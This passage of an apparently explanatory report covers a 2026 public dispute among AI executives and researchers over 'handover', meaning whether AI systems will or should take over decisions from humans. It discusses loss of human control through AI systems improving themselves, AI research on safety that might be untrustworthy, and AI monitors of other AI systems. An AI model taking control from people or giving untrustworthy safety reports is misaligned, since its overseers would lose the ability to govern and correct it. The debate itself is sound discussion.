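Amodei answered the same day in a long post on X. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it produces better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, nobody should trade self-determination for efficiency, and he thought the same argument applied word for word to government by AI.

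He then distinguished using AI to govern from using it for particular tasks. He thought letting AI drive cars, design drugs or write whole programs would save many lives, but he listed several reasons for limits. AI that builds its own successors might improve too fast for people to control. Some deployments might destroy jobs before workers could adapt. AI systems' research on AI safety might be untrustworthy. And people might want to keep doing some things themselves, even if machines did them better.

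The post was fairly successful at correcting what Axios's readers might have believed about Amodei himself. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, said that as far as he knew, it matched Amodei's other public statements. Amodei's moral position also resembled Ball's. Both think self-government should not be sacrificed for better results, although they work for rival companies and many readers would have placed them on opposite sides.

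The Straits Times, using a report by the news agency AFP, listed two earlier remarks that Amodei's post did not address. In February he had said that people would want to hand life-critical and safety-critical cases over to AI, which fits his distinction between tasks and government. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans. He could have predicted this and still regretted it, but it is fair to ask how voters would stay in charge of a society in which machines gave the orders.

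Much of the confusion came from running forecasts and values together. Separating them shows how differently the main participants answered.

| Person | Will AI end up in charge? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Not inevitably, though he admits he could be wrong | No |
| The man at a laboratory whom Teslo quotes | Yes, once superintelligence exists | He would prefer another outcome, but extinction would be worse |
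| Alexander, as Teslo reads him | He considers what to do if someone builds a godlike AI | Yes, if people are satisfied that it is fully aligned |
| Amodei | He predicted in 2024 that AI systems would be leaders | No, because government should remain democratic |

Amodei's denial could not show what other people at Anthropic believe. A spokesperson had told Axios that Amodei consistently supports human oversight and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control, but neither statement covers other employees' views. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a republished Axios story, reports that people familiar with discussions at the company still described as common the belief that AI *will* take over decisions now made by humans. Many employees could share that expectation with Ball's silent consensus and still agree with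 everything in Amodei's post. Anthropic could find out with an anonymous survey that asked staff separately what they expected and what they wanted.

According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, spoke for himself and disavowed the silent consensus. His statement is evidence that not everyone there accepts handover, though people who reject a suspect view have less reason to stay anonymous than people who hold it.

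### Slogans and interests

Amodei's post also accused some rival chief executives, without naming them, of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated phrases such as "human control and agency" but did nothing different in their products and avoided the hard questions behind the phrases. According to CIOL, he also said that Anthropic automates tasks in much the same way as its competitors.

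The charge has some merit. Stix and Maas warned that people can agree on words that commit nobody to anything, and "AI should be just a tool" is a good example. A company could sell software that replaces an entire legal department and still call it a tool. The slogan would become informative if Altman and Wang listed the decisions their systems should never make, even when the systems would decide better than people.

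His own appeal to "legitimate democratic processes" is open to the same complaint. Obsolete asked him whether any public would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labour, or to let AI systems improve themselves. It also drew attention to his timetable. He has told CBS that some form of joint oversight by democratic governments might be the right direction but would take years to arrange, and has written that extremely powerful AI could exist as early as next year. Earlier in 2026 he suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but said he would not involve them now because legislatures are so slow.

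Amodei could reply that companies do not usually hold a referendum before inventing something, and that elected governments remain free to restrict his invention. This is a good reply for an ordinary product, but it is less convincing for one that he expects to transform society before legislators, whom he considers too slow, can act. Obsolete accepts that people may reasonably let machines make particular decisions for them, but objects to a few technologists making that choice permanently for everyone else.

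All the executives had money at stake. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, and on the day of the dispute the price fell below its first-day level. A reputation for wanting machines to rule could frighten customers and regulators, and OpenAI and Meta, which compete with Anthropic, would benefit if it got that reputation. Anthropic also had reasons to sound enthusiastic about automation. It told investors in a filing that each version of Claude speeds up the development of the next and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei said publicly that this kind of self-improvement might need limits, but did not say where they should be.

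Views varied more within companies than the executives' statements might suggest. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants to keep humans in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Another OpenAI employee, who posts under the name roon, said that opposing handover in principle is easy, but organisations have prospered for decades by turning more of their operations over to machines. A minister who took Altman's words as OpenAI's view and the slide as Anthropic's would misjudge some people at both companies.

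### Whether the dispute helped

Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no stable plan for avoiding it if they build superintelligence. In his view, every alternative to handover except not building superintelligence is at least as bad. On this account, whether Amodei's or Altman's plans would lead to handover matters more than whether they approve of it, and is a better question than the one Axios had asked. Someone who disagreed could describe how humans would keep control, as Barak tried to do, and others could then look for the flaw.

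That was an improvement, and it came from people who set out an argument at length. The executives' shorter statements were less productive. Wang's post stated a principle that few people would dispute in public. Three days later the argument was largely about who had said what and why, and Musk contributed only a repost of Amodei's statement with the word "Interesting". "Handoverism" also became a convenient label for people with very different views, from Alexander, who would deliberately give a trusted AI control, to the resigned man at the laboratory.

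The leaders of three of the largest AI developers have now publicly rejected handover, and they lost little by doing so. An employee who publicly supported it would be contradicting her own chief executive and might see her words in a headline about surrendering free will. Some employees who favour it may misrepresent their views (preference falsification), and others may say nothing. Alexander does not work for these companies and can keep defending the idea under his own name, but an engineer who agrees with him may defend it only in private, as the man who spoke to Teslo did.
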